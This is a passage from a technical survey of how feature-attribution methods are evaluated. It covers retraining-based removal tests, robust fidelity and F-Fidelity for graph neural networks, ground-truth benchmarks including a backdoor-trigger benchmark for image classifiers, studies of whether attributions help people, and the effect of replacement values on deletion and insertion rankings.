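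| Pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle can erase a bird's whole head, while removing scattered pixels leaves similar pixels nearby. A method that produces compact maps therefore has a large advantage over a scattered random ranking, even if the maps don't depend on the network. This affects how to interpret the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely. A random rectangle would have been a fairer control for these two methods.

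Song and colleagues then applied two filters to real attribution maps. One blurred the map slightly, and the other replaced each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 × 3 square. They compared each filtered map with the original across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, giving 81 comparisons per filter for each test. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The other filter improved them in 74 and 76.

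Neither filter uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about the network. In symbols, let $Z$ stand for the network and the attribution method, $A$ for the original map and $\tilde{A}$ for the processed one. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map. That is correct, but the better score may still partly reflect a more accurate ranking. If the original attribution scores are noisy, averaging neighbouring ones can bring each closer to the true importance of its region, which can improve the ranking without adding information to the map. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias because they contain no information about the network.

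The same effect had appeared in 2021 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, which introduces the method InputIBA. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than InputIBA under ROAR, but smoothing InputIBA's maps removed the difference.

### Removing only some of an explanatory subgraph

The problem of unfamiliar inputs is particularly clear on graphs. In MUTAG, the NO₂ group that marks many mutagenic molecules contains only two bonds, while the molecules average about 30 atoms. Fidelity− requires the network to classify those two bonds alone, though it was not trained on any molecule that small.

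Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give an example of a correct explanation that fails for this reason. Keeping only the ground-truth subgraph of one molecule lowered the predicted probability by 0.627. They also built a misleading explanation that lacked the information about the label. Keeping only that subgraph raised the probability by 0.030, so the misleading explanation scored much better on Fidelity−.

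They decided against retraining because a tester may not be able to retrain the network in question. Instead, they keep each altered graph close to the original. Let $\Psi(G)$ be the explanatory subgraph of a graph $G$, and let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that selects each edge with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. For a class $y$, robust fidelity has two forms:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(G)_y - f\bigl(G - E_{\alpha_1}(\Psi(G))\bigr)_y\Bigr]$$

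$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(G)_y - f\bigl(\Psi(G) + E_{\alpha_2}(G - \Psi(G))\bigr)_y\Bigr]$$

The modified Fidelity+ removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanatory edges. The modified Fidelity− keeps all the explanatory edges and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the others. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph intact, so both measures are always zero. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and average over 50 random samples.

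Suppose a classifier outputs a probability of 0.9 for molecules with an intact NO₂ group and at least ten bonds, and 0.1 for all others. One molecule has 22 bonds, including the two in its only NO₂ group. Keeping only the NO₂ group lowers the output to 0.1, so the correct explanation gets a Fidelity− of 0.8, which is a very bad score. The robust version of Fidelity− also keeps about 18 of the other 20 bonds, so the output stays at 0.9 and the score is almost exactly 0, as it should be.

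To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues degraded ground-truth subgraphs in controlled steps, deleting some correct edges and adding some irrelevant ones. They then compared each measure with the number of edges that differed between the explanation and the ground truth. The table gives the rank correlations for the GCN and for GIN, which sums the neighbours' vectors. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are synthetic trees with rings or 3 × 3 grids attached. A perfect measure would score −1 in the Fidelity+ columns and 1 in the Fidelity− columns.

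| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
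| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large, but its scope is narrower than the table suggests. Because fidelity does not account for an explanation's size, Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation among explanations with the same share of irrelevant edges added, then averaged the results. The near-perfect values therefore show that robust fidelity detects missing edges, but not that it penalises irrelevant ones that were added.

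On Tree-Grid with GIN, every measure ranked the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN may generalise poorly on this task, but they report a test accuracy of 97% for GIN, against 94% for the GCN. GIN may instead have learned to classify the nodes without using the grids as intended, in which case the fidelity measures could be right and the supposed ground truth wrong.

The results also depend on the chosen shares. On Tree-Cycles with the GCN, the correlation for Fidelity+ had the wrong sign when $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. Zheng and colleagues could detect this because they had ground-truth explanations. Without them, a tester would have to guess how much of the explanation to remove.

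Removing only a few of an explanation's edges makes redundant evidence harder to detect. Suppose a classifier's output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 only when every NO₂ group in the molecule has lost at least one bond, and each bond in the explanation is removed with probability $\alpha_1 = 0.1$. If the molecule has one group, the chance that it loses at least one of its two bonds is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so robust Fidelity+ is $0.19 \times 0.8 \approx 0.15$. If it has two groups, both must lose a bond, and the score for an explanation that contains both falls to $0.19^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.03$. Ordinary Fidelity+ is 0.8 in both cases.

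The repeated sampling takes extra time, though far less than retraining would on large networks. It increased the time needed to test the ground-truth explanations for the GCN from 57 to 302 seconds on MUTAG and from 4 to 64 seconds on Tree-Grid.

### Retraining graph networks

Amara and colleagues took the opposite approach with GInX-Eval, which adapts ROAR to graphs. They remove the top 10% of the explanatory edges from every graph, continue training the existing network on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs. They then repeat this at higher levels of removal. Continuing the training of an existing network is called fine-tuning, and it is usually quicker than starting from random weights. The score after removing a share $t$ of the edges is

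$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{accuracy}(t),$$

so higher is better. A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1 - t)\bigl(\mathrm{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\bigr)$$

If removing the first 10% of edges lowers accuracy by 0.4 and removing more doesn't change it, EdgeRank is 0.4. If the same drop occurs only between 80% and 90% of edges removed, EdgeRank is 0.08.

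Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on graphs that contain either house or grid patterns. Before fine-tuning, removing the irrelevant edges first reduced the network's accuracy, even though the patterns were still there. After fine-tuning, it did not. Removing the ground-truth edges first made accuracy fall sharply after 10% of the edges were gone, while removing edges in random order began to affect accuracy after 20%.

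On six datasets, they found that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, PGExplainer and RCExplainer (which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction) were no better than random. GNNExplainer did better than the gradient methods, which contradicts the rankings from ordinary fidelity tests.

But on every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the ground-truth edges. Amara and colleagues explain that a random selection usually includes a few of the important edges, and removing just those can be enough to break the pattern. If so, even a perfect explanation would be hard to distinguish from a random one, so a method's failure to beat random is weak evidence against it. The comparison is more informative on Benzene, where the ground truth beats random.

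How parts are removed matters even after fine-tuning. When Amara and colleagues removed 90% of the edges from MUTAG in the ground-truth order, deleting them lowered accuracy by 28%, but setting their weights to zero lowered it by only 10%. One type of layer they used adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's vector instead of multiplying the two. A weight of zero therefore leaves the neighbour's vector in the message, and a fine-tuned network can learn to use it.

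Fine-tuning takes a moderate amount of time on graphs of this size. Each run took between 24 and 291 seconds, so with ten levels and five repetitions, the slowest case would need about four hours per attribution method. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating other measures rather than for routine use.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps

Retraining the network on inputs with parts removed gets it used to the gaps, but also lets it use their shape to predict the class. Robust fidelity avoids retraining, but it relies on the original network still working when inputs change slightly. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random parts removed, then test every attribution method on this one copy. Because the random gaps do not depend on any attribution, their shape carries no information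 about the class.

The tester must also make sure that the test never removes more than the fine-tuning did. Suppose an input has $N$ parts and the fine-tuning removed up to a share $\beta$ of them. For an explanation of $s$ parts, the two tests remove at random

$$\min(\alpha^+ s,\ \beta N) \text{ explanatory parts} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min\bigl(\alpha^-(N - s),\ \beta N\bigr) \text{ other parts.}$$

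Here $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$ are the shares that the tester would remove without a limit. For a 32 × 32 image and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 102 pixels. If an explanation covers half the image, or 512 pixels, and $\alpha^+ = 0.5$, the limit lowers the number of removed pixels from 256 to 102.

Under idealised assumptions, the limit also makes it possible to find the right size for an explanation. For example, suppose 100 equally important pixels determine the class of a 1,000-pixel image, and the attribution ranks those pixels first. With $\alpha^+ = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the test removes at most 50 pixels. An explanation of 50 pixels loses 25 decisive ones, and an explanation of 100 loses 50. An explanation of 200 also loses 50 pixels, but on average only 25 of them are decisive. The score is therefore highest when the explanation contains 100 pixels, the number that determine the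 class.

Real attributions do not come with a correct ranking, so Zheng and colleagues created one. They mixed 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% random noise into the map from a good attribution method, which should make the six versions steadily worse. They then measured how well each test recovered this order, using explanations that ranged from 5% to 95% of the image. The following rank correlations are for removing the highest-ranked pixels from a ResNet's input, with the scores combined over all explanation sizes. A value of −1 means the test recovered the order perfectly, and 1 means it reversed the order.

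| Dataset and starting map | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is the best or joint best in every row. In three of the four rows, robust fidelity does equally well without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement seems to come from the limited random removal. Fine-tuning makes a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and even there the recovered order is far from perfect. When the tester instead kept the highest-ranked pixels, all four tests recovered the order perfectly in every row, so that version of the experiment cannot show which test is better.

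Adding noise to a map also breaks up its shape, so the least noisy version is usually the most compact. A test that only rewarded compactness could therefore rank the versions in the intended order. The ROAR results for Grad-CAM do not fit this explanation, because ROAR scored compact maps higher in Song and colleagues' experiments but scored the noisy versions higher here. Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor ROAR results to leakage through the masks and possible problems in retraining. Mixing in noise as smooth as the original map would separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of shape.

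### What the adjustments assume

Each adjustment removes some of the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, but it requires an assumption that researchers who prefer the unchanged model can dispute.

| Adjustment | Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after each removal (ROAR, GInX-Eval) | The new network relies on the same features as the original | It can switch to features that the original ignored |
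| Blending the gaps into the image (ROAD) | The filled region is close to a natural image and adds no new evidence | A large smooth patch is also unusual in a photograph |
| Removing only a few parts (robust fidelity) | The response to small changes shows what the network relies on | Redundant parts may have no effect until many of them are gone |
| Fine-tuning on random gaps (F-Fidelity) | Fine-tuning does not change the network's reasons for its predictions | A network that must cope with gaps may learn to rely on more features |

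F-Fidelity's assumption, that a fine-tuned copy of the network can substitute for the original, is the easiest to check. A tester can compare the two networks' predictions and attributions on intact inputs. Clear disagreement would show that the copy is a poor substitute, though agreement would not prove that the two networks use the same features.

The dispute is partly about what an attribution is for. Retraining helps a scientist who uses a classifier to learn which parts of a molecule are linked to toxicity, because that is a question about the data. An engineer investigating why a deployed classifier made a particular mistake needs to know what that classifier used. If it relied on a replaceable feature, it doesn't matter to the engineer that another network could manage without that feature.

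Running a test both with and without retraining is more informative than doing either alone. If accuracy falls in both cases, and by more than it does for random gaps of a similar shape, the removed parts probably held information that the original network used and a new one could not easily replace. If accuracy falls only without retraining, the original network may have relied on replaceable features, or it may have done worse because it was not trained on inputs with parts removed. Filling the same gaps with several replacement values can help distinguish these explanations, since a drop caused by one kind of filling is less likely to appear with all of them.

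Developers of a new classifier can avoid much of the problem by training it from the start on inputs with parts removed at random, though this may change which features it learns to use.

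## Scoring attributions against features known to matter

Removal tests alter the input or the network, and either change adds an assumption. A tester who already knows which features determine the network's output needs neither change. The tester can compute the attribution on an ordinary input and compare it with the known features, without choosing a replacement value or worrying about how the network handles a strange image. The score is also easier to interpret, because a perfect attribution gets the maximum. Nobody knows what deletion score a perfect attribution would get on a given photograph, so a disappointing score may reflect a poor attribution or just a difficult image.

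Photographs and molecules rarely come with a record of which features matter, so researchers have to create cases where this is known. Most construct the data so that certain features determine the label, which is easy but doesn't show which features the trained network uses. Others construct the network itself so that the features it uses are known.

### Datasets with an inserted pattern

The usual graph benchmarks attach small motifs to a larger graph. BA-Shapes attaches five-node houses to a random base graph, and the network labels each node as the roof, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base graph. In Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, the network predicts only whether a node belongs to an attached ring or grid. The tester treats the motif containing a node as the correct explanation and measures how much of it an attribution ranks near the top, as in the recall scores on BACommunity.

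The image benchmark CLEVR-XAI works similarly. A network answers questions about artificial scenes, and when a question concerns a single object, that object's pixels are the expected explanation. BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an announcement from a Berlin research institute, reports that layer-wise relevance propagation was among the best of eleven methods. Wojciech Samek, one of the benchmark's three creators, also helped develop that method. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) criticise the benchmark in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* because its objects cast shadows. A network could use a shadow to recognise an object, and a faithful attribution would then score lower for highlighting pixels outside the object's outline.

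### Other routes to the right label

The shadows are one case of a general problem. The builder of a dataset knows what determines the labels, but training rewards a network for correct labels however it arrives at them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both designed to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but their test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A faithful attribution for this network would give no weight to the central objects, so a tester scoring it against the designed features would mark it wrong.

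*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes how the same thing happens on graphs. Two of these pitfalls are easy to see in *DT+GNN* (2022), which introduces a graph network that people can read. Each node is in one of a few states, and small decision trees update the state by counting the node's neighbours in each state. On most of the datasets tested, the network is about as accurate as GIN despite being readable.

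- **Bias terms.** On BA-2Motifs, the readable network learned only what a house is. If at least five nodes are in the "house" state, it predicts a house, and otherwise it predicts a ring. No part of the ring is responsible for a ring prediction, but the answer key lists the whole ring.
- **Redundant evidence.** In Tree-Cycles, only ring nodes and the root of the tree have exactly two neighbours. The network therefore recognises a ring node by checking whether its neighbours have two neighbours each. It decides after two rounds of message passing, before any node could have received information from the whole ring. A faithful attribution highlights the nodes two steps away, and the tester counts the rest of the ring as missed.
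- **Trivial explanations.** Suppose a single edge joins a house to the base graph at one of its bottom corners. The nodes within two steps of the roof are then exactly the five nodes of the house. An "attribution" that always selects this neighbourhood gets full marks for the roof without using the network at all.
- **Weak networks.** An answer key describes the network only if the network has learned the task. In the *DT+GNN* experiments, GIN reached at least 97% accuracy on the synthetic datasets but only 81% to 88% on the three sets of molecules.

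Even a network that does use the house may not need all of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the squares and triangles inside the house predict the label nearly as well as the whole house. An attribution that selects only the triangle may correctly identify what the network uses and still have a recall of only 50%.

Sometimes the explanation treated as correct is also wrong about the data. Several papers use NO₂ groups as the correct explanation for MUTAG, but *DT+GNN* points out that every molecule in MUTAG has such a group, so its presence cannot separate the classes. A rule based on counting the atoms' bonds classifies 89% of the molecules correctly, about as well as GIN. Part of the confusion comes from papers that use a different dataset, Mutagenicity, and call it MUTAG. Zheng and colleagues' tests of robust fidelity probably use Mutagenicity, since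 the molecules in them have about 30 atoms, while those in the original MUTAG average about 18.

### Better answer keys for graphs

One response is to design tasks that give the network fewer ways to reach the right answer. Faber and colleagues released three datasets. In one, Infection, a node's label depends on its distance from the nearest infected node, so the network has to pass information along the path between them. ShapeGGen, a later synthetic graph generator, varies graph size and structure and is meant to avoid redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial explanations. Such designs make it more plausible that a network uses the features marked as correct, but they cannot guarantee that a particular trained network does.

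*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, 2023) tests attributions on MixMotif, a dataset in which a setting $\gamma$ controls how closely the type of base graph is tied to the type of motif. At $\gamma = 0$ the base graph carries no information about the label, but at higher values a network can classify many graphs by their base alone. Zhao trained one network on unbiased data and another on biased data, then checked whether attributions exposed the bias. The correct attribution for the biased network is unknown, but if the two networks rely on different parts of a graph and a method gives the same attribution for both, at least one of the attributions is wrong.

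Recent benchmarks have moved from synthetic graphs towards real ones. B-XAIC, by Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), contains 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with a known reason for each label. This removes the doubts about chemistry that arise with MUTAG, and the molecules are far more varied than a random base graph with a house attached. Tortorella (2025) built 15 datasets from real graphs and used motifs mined from the data as approximate answers. A mined motif is weaker evidence than a rule that defines the label, because it may only occur alongside the features that matter. In both benchmarks the answers describe the data, so a tester still has to check whether the network uses those features. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, 2025) focuses on the model instead.

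A removal test can check whether the known explanation matters to the model. On most of the datasets Amara and colleagues tested, removing that explanation harmed the model's performance after fine-tuning no more than removing random edges did. Small differences in how well attribution methods agree with the explanation therefore mean little on those datasets.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by designing the data and choosing every weight themselves instead of training the network, so they know exactly what it computes. In their main task, each image contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to identify the colour that covers the most pixels.

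The network begins with a detector for each colour. Let $I_N(x)$ be a small group of neurons that outputs 1 if a pixel's intensity $x$ equals $N$ and 0 for any other whole number. The detector for an orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0 is

$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\bigr),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A matching pixel gives $3 - 2 = 1$. A pixel with a blue value of 10 instead of 0 gives $2 - 2 = 0$. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and the largest total wins. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters, and pixels of the same colour matter equally. Pixels of the predicted colour raise its probability, and those of competing colours lower it.

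To score an attribution, let $a_j$ be the score of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let $g_j$ be 1 for a relevant pixel and 0 for any other. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two, called the F₁ score, is at least 0.5. The results depended heavily on the settings:

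- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when their replacement value was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed with black, (0, 0, 0). The two colours are hard to tell apart by eye.
- LIME passed with one algorithm for dividing the image into segments and failed with another. A third passed at 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6.
- DeepSHAP, a variant of SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed only when the tester ignored the signs.
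- Grad-CAM and two methods based on masks passed at finding the pixels that supported the prediction, after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the answer key to allow for coarse maps.

A failure here disproves any claim that a method, with those settings, works on every network of this kind. A pass proves much less because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, their network does not fully resemble a trained one. For example, its colour detectors stop responding when a pixel's intensity changes by a single step, whereas trained filters usually respond more gradually. This difference could greatly affect gradient-based methods.

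### Planting a trigger during training

Yang and colleagues train a network to rely on a feature they choose, using a technique from computer security called a backdoor attack. The attacker stamps a pattern, the trigger, on some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but predicts the target class when the trigger is present. In their experiments, the trigger produced the target class in up to 100% of cases.

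This gives unusually strong evidence about what the network uses. If it labels a clean photograph "stop sign" and the stamped copy "speed limit", the trigger must be responsible for the change, because the two images are otherwise identical. Their benchmark, BackX, uses such pairs as follows:

1. Compute the attribution for the target class on the stamped image.
2. Select the highest-ranked pixels and replace them with the same pixels from the clean image.
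3. Record how often the network still predicts the target class. This is the attack success rate, and lower is better.
4. Separately, measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels among those selected.

Only trigger recall avoids altering the image. The attack success rate comes from a removal test, but the replacement value is obvious because the clean image gives each pixel's original value. A partly restored image lies between the clean image and the one with the trigger, both of which the network handles reliably. It may still be slightly unfamiliar to the network, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but much less so than a photograph with grey holes.

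The two scores can differ because the network may use only part of the trigger. Suppose it reacts to only one corner, which makes up a quarter of the pattern. An attribution that highlights just this corner has a trigger recall of 25%, yet restoring the corner removes the target label. The attack success rate is the fairer measure in this case.

A lower success rate could also come from pixels that merely disrupt the target class. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how far the logit of the original class recovers. If this logit is 10 on the clean image, 2 on the stamped one and 8 after restoration, the recovery is $(8 - 2)/(10 - 2) = 0.75$. All the methods were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the original one.

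Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. Gradient methods and variants of Integrated Gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method, whose maps are too coarse to pick out fine triggers. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and Integrated Gradients and its relatives did best on GTSRB. Gradients also located triggers better when their absolute values were used, which is consistent with the effect of squaring the scores in ROAR. But Yang and colleagues chose such settings for each family using results on the same three datasets, which may have made some methods look better than they are. They left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, so the benchmark doesn't show how removal-based methods compare.

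More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network learns an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights much. Alternatively, the network may rely on only a small part of an obvious trigger, so faithful attributions would cover less of it.

### Removal scores compared with known answers

When the important features are known, they can also be used to check the perturbation tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of their colour-counting network. One ignores every colour outside the design. The other has extra channels that respond to such colours and feed into the totals through random connections, which imitates a trained network's erratic output on unfamiliar images. They ranked attribution methods by F₁ score against the known features and by three perturbation tests, including Sensitivity-N, Ancona and colleagues' correlation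 test. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the F₁ ranking, where 1 means the same order.

| Network's response to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Agreement is lower for all three tests when unknown colours disturb the network, and it disappears for insertion. This is good evidence that out-of-distribution inputs can change which method scores best, because the two networks behave identically on normal images. The exact values are less certain because they come from few methods.

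Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain why insertion reached only 0.42 on the network that ignores unknown colours. One possible reason is that insertion depends only on the order of the scores, while F₁ also depends on their size. Suppose an attribution gives one of 100 relevant pixels a score of 1, the other 99 a score of 0.1, and everything else 0. Every relevant pixel ranks above every irrelevant one and the precision is perfect, but the recall is $(1 + 9.9)/100 \approx 0.11$ and the F₁ score is about 0.20, so the method fails.

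On graphs, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes a score that combines necessity and sufficiency. It reports strong agreement between rankings of methods by this score and rankings by match to the known explanations on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules. On BACommunity, however, Fidelity+ and recall of the motif ranked some methods differently. Neither result shows which score is better, because the trained networks may not have used the whole motif. The same doubt applies to the motifs that Zheng and colleagues used to validate robust fidelity. Azzolin (2026) instead tests faithfulness measures on explanations known to be unfaithful.

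### Whether attributions help people

An attribution can match the network's reasons and still be of little use to the person reading it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by asking whether attributions help people predict what a classifier will do. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the screening for the three main experiments:

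- A classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- A classifier of leaves from two plant families used details that non-experts would not know to look for.
- A standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would fail.

Each participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions. Some groups also saw an attribution for each image. Participants then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without attributions, and repeated the process twice with new examples. In the husky and fox experiments, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so participants who just named the animal would score 50%. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions and did not depend on the classifier.

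The utility score divides a group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

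Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit for huskies and wolves, as did saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a background and fine maps suit the veins and edges of a leaf. No method helped with the foxes. A map shows which regions influenced the classifier but not which features it used there, so a highlighted ear is little help if the ears of both species look alike. In support of this explanation, the highlighted regions of the two classes were more similar for the foxes than in most of the other comparisons.

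Deletion scores did not predict which methods would be useful to people. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, and insertion and a correlation-based fidelity score did no better. This is a good reason not to choose a method for human use by its deletion score alone. Deletion may still be a good measure of faithfulness, because people may fail to understand a faithful map. The evidence also comes mainly from six methods on two tasks, because no method helped on the fox task.

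Later results are mixed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an experiment in which explanations made people less likely to follow an AI system's bad advice about a maze, though both the task and the explanations were artificial. It also compares two fraud detection studies that used the same group of experts. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that explanations improved the experts' results, but Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) changed the setup slightly and found no significant difference.

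## Whether rankings survive a change of replacement value, metric or dataset

A benchmark's ranking of attribution methods is most useful if it holds under a different test setup. If only the replacement value changes, the network and the attributions stay the same, so a method that drops from first place to last has not become less faithful. A change of dataset or network is harder to interpret, because a method can describe one network well and another badly. On images, either kind of change usually alters the complete ranking, but some pairs of methods keep their order. The evidence on graphs is more limited but suggests the same pattern.

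### Eleven replacement values

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested the effect of the replacement value directly. Their manuscript carries the date June 2024, but they did not post it until December 2025. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then repeated the deletion test with different replacement values. Across their experiments they used eleven:

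- a single colour, which could be zero, a random colour, the median colour, the mean colour of the dataset or the mean colour of the image
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- a scrambled version of the image, made by breaking it down into waves and shuffling either their strengths or their positions

The deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement value that a researcher could choose a value to favour a particular method. Picard and colleagues plot the ranks but give no coefficient of agreement, so it is hard to say how much two typical rankings differed.

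The insertion ranking was much steadier than the deletion ranking. They attribute this to insertion starting from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is far from any real photograph. The best methods are those that restore something recognisable in the fewest steps, whatever the starting image looks like. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was less steady than on the ResNet50.

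### Unfamiliar images and lost information

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement value should remove information without making the image unfamiliar to the network. To measure unfamiliarity, they take the features that the network computes just before its final layer and find the closest training image. If $h(x)$ stands for these features, the score of an altered image $x'$ is

$$\min_{j}\,\lVert h(x') - h(x_j)\rVert,$$

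where $x_j$ runs over the training images. To measure the removal of information, they record how far the network's logits fall as the replacement spreads across the image.

By the first measure, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. The paper concludes that insertion mostly reflects how a network handles out-of-distribution images, and that deletion could be reliable if the replacement value removed information precisely.

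The conclusion about deletion is too optimistic, because the part of the curve that contributes most of the score may not determine which ranking of patches scores better. In the earlier example with four patches, the better ranking gave outputs of 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The intact image and the image with one patch missing contribute 1.40 of the total of 1.75, or 80%. The other ranking gave 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. The totals differ by 0.80, and most of that difference, 0.50, comes from images with at least half their patches missing.

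None of the standard replacement values did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar. Several did not work as blank inputs, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the replacement value.

Filling the gaps with a generative model has a different problem, which is that the model can put back the feature that was removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly ranks the snow first. If the tester removes the snow and the generative model fills the gap with new snow based on the rest of the picture, the network's output stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues therefore want a replacement that does not depend on the image.

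They propose a replacement that depends on the network instead. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. They fix the strengths $r$ at the average for the dataset and search for the phases $\varphi$ that bring the network's features as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\bigl\lVert h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

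Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. If the features are all zero, the final layer's output depends only on its fixed bias terms, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The resulting images look very different for different networks. On the ResNet50, this replacement balanced the two measures better than the standard replacements did.

Part of that success follows from the design. If an image's features are all zero, its distance from the training data is at most the length of the shortest training vector, even if no photograph has features near zero. The search also drives features toward zero only for the complete replacement image, whereas a removal test pastes pieces of that image into a photograph. The new replacement may still be an improvement, but Picard and colleagues do not check whether it gives more accurate rankings, for example on a network whose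 important features are known.

### The same problem in a linear model

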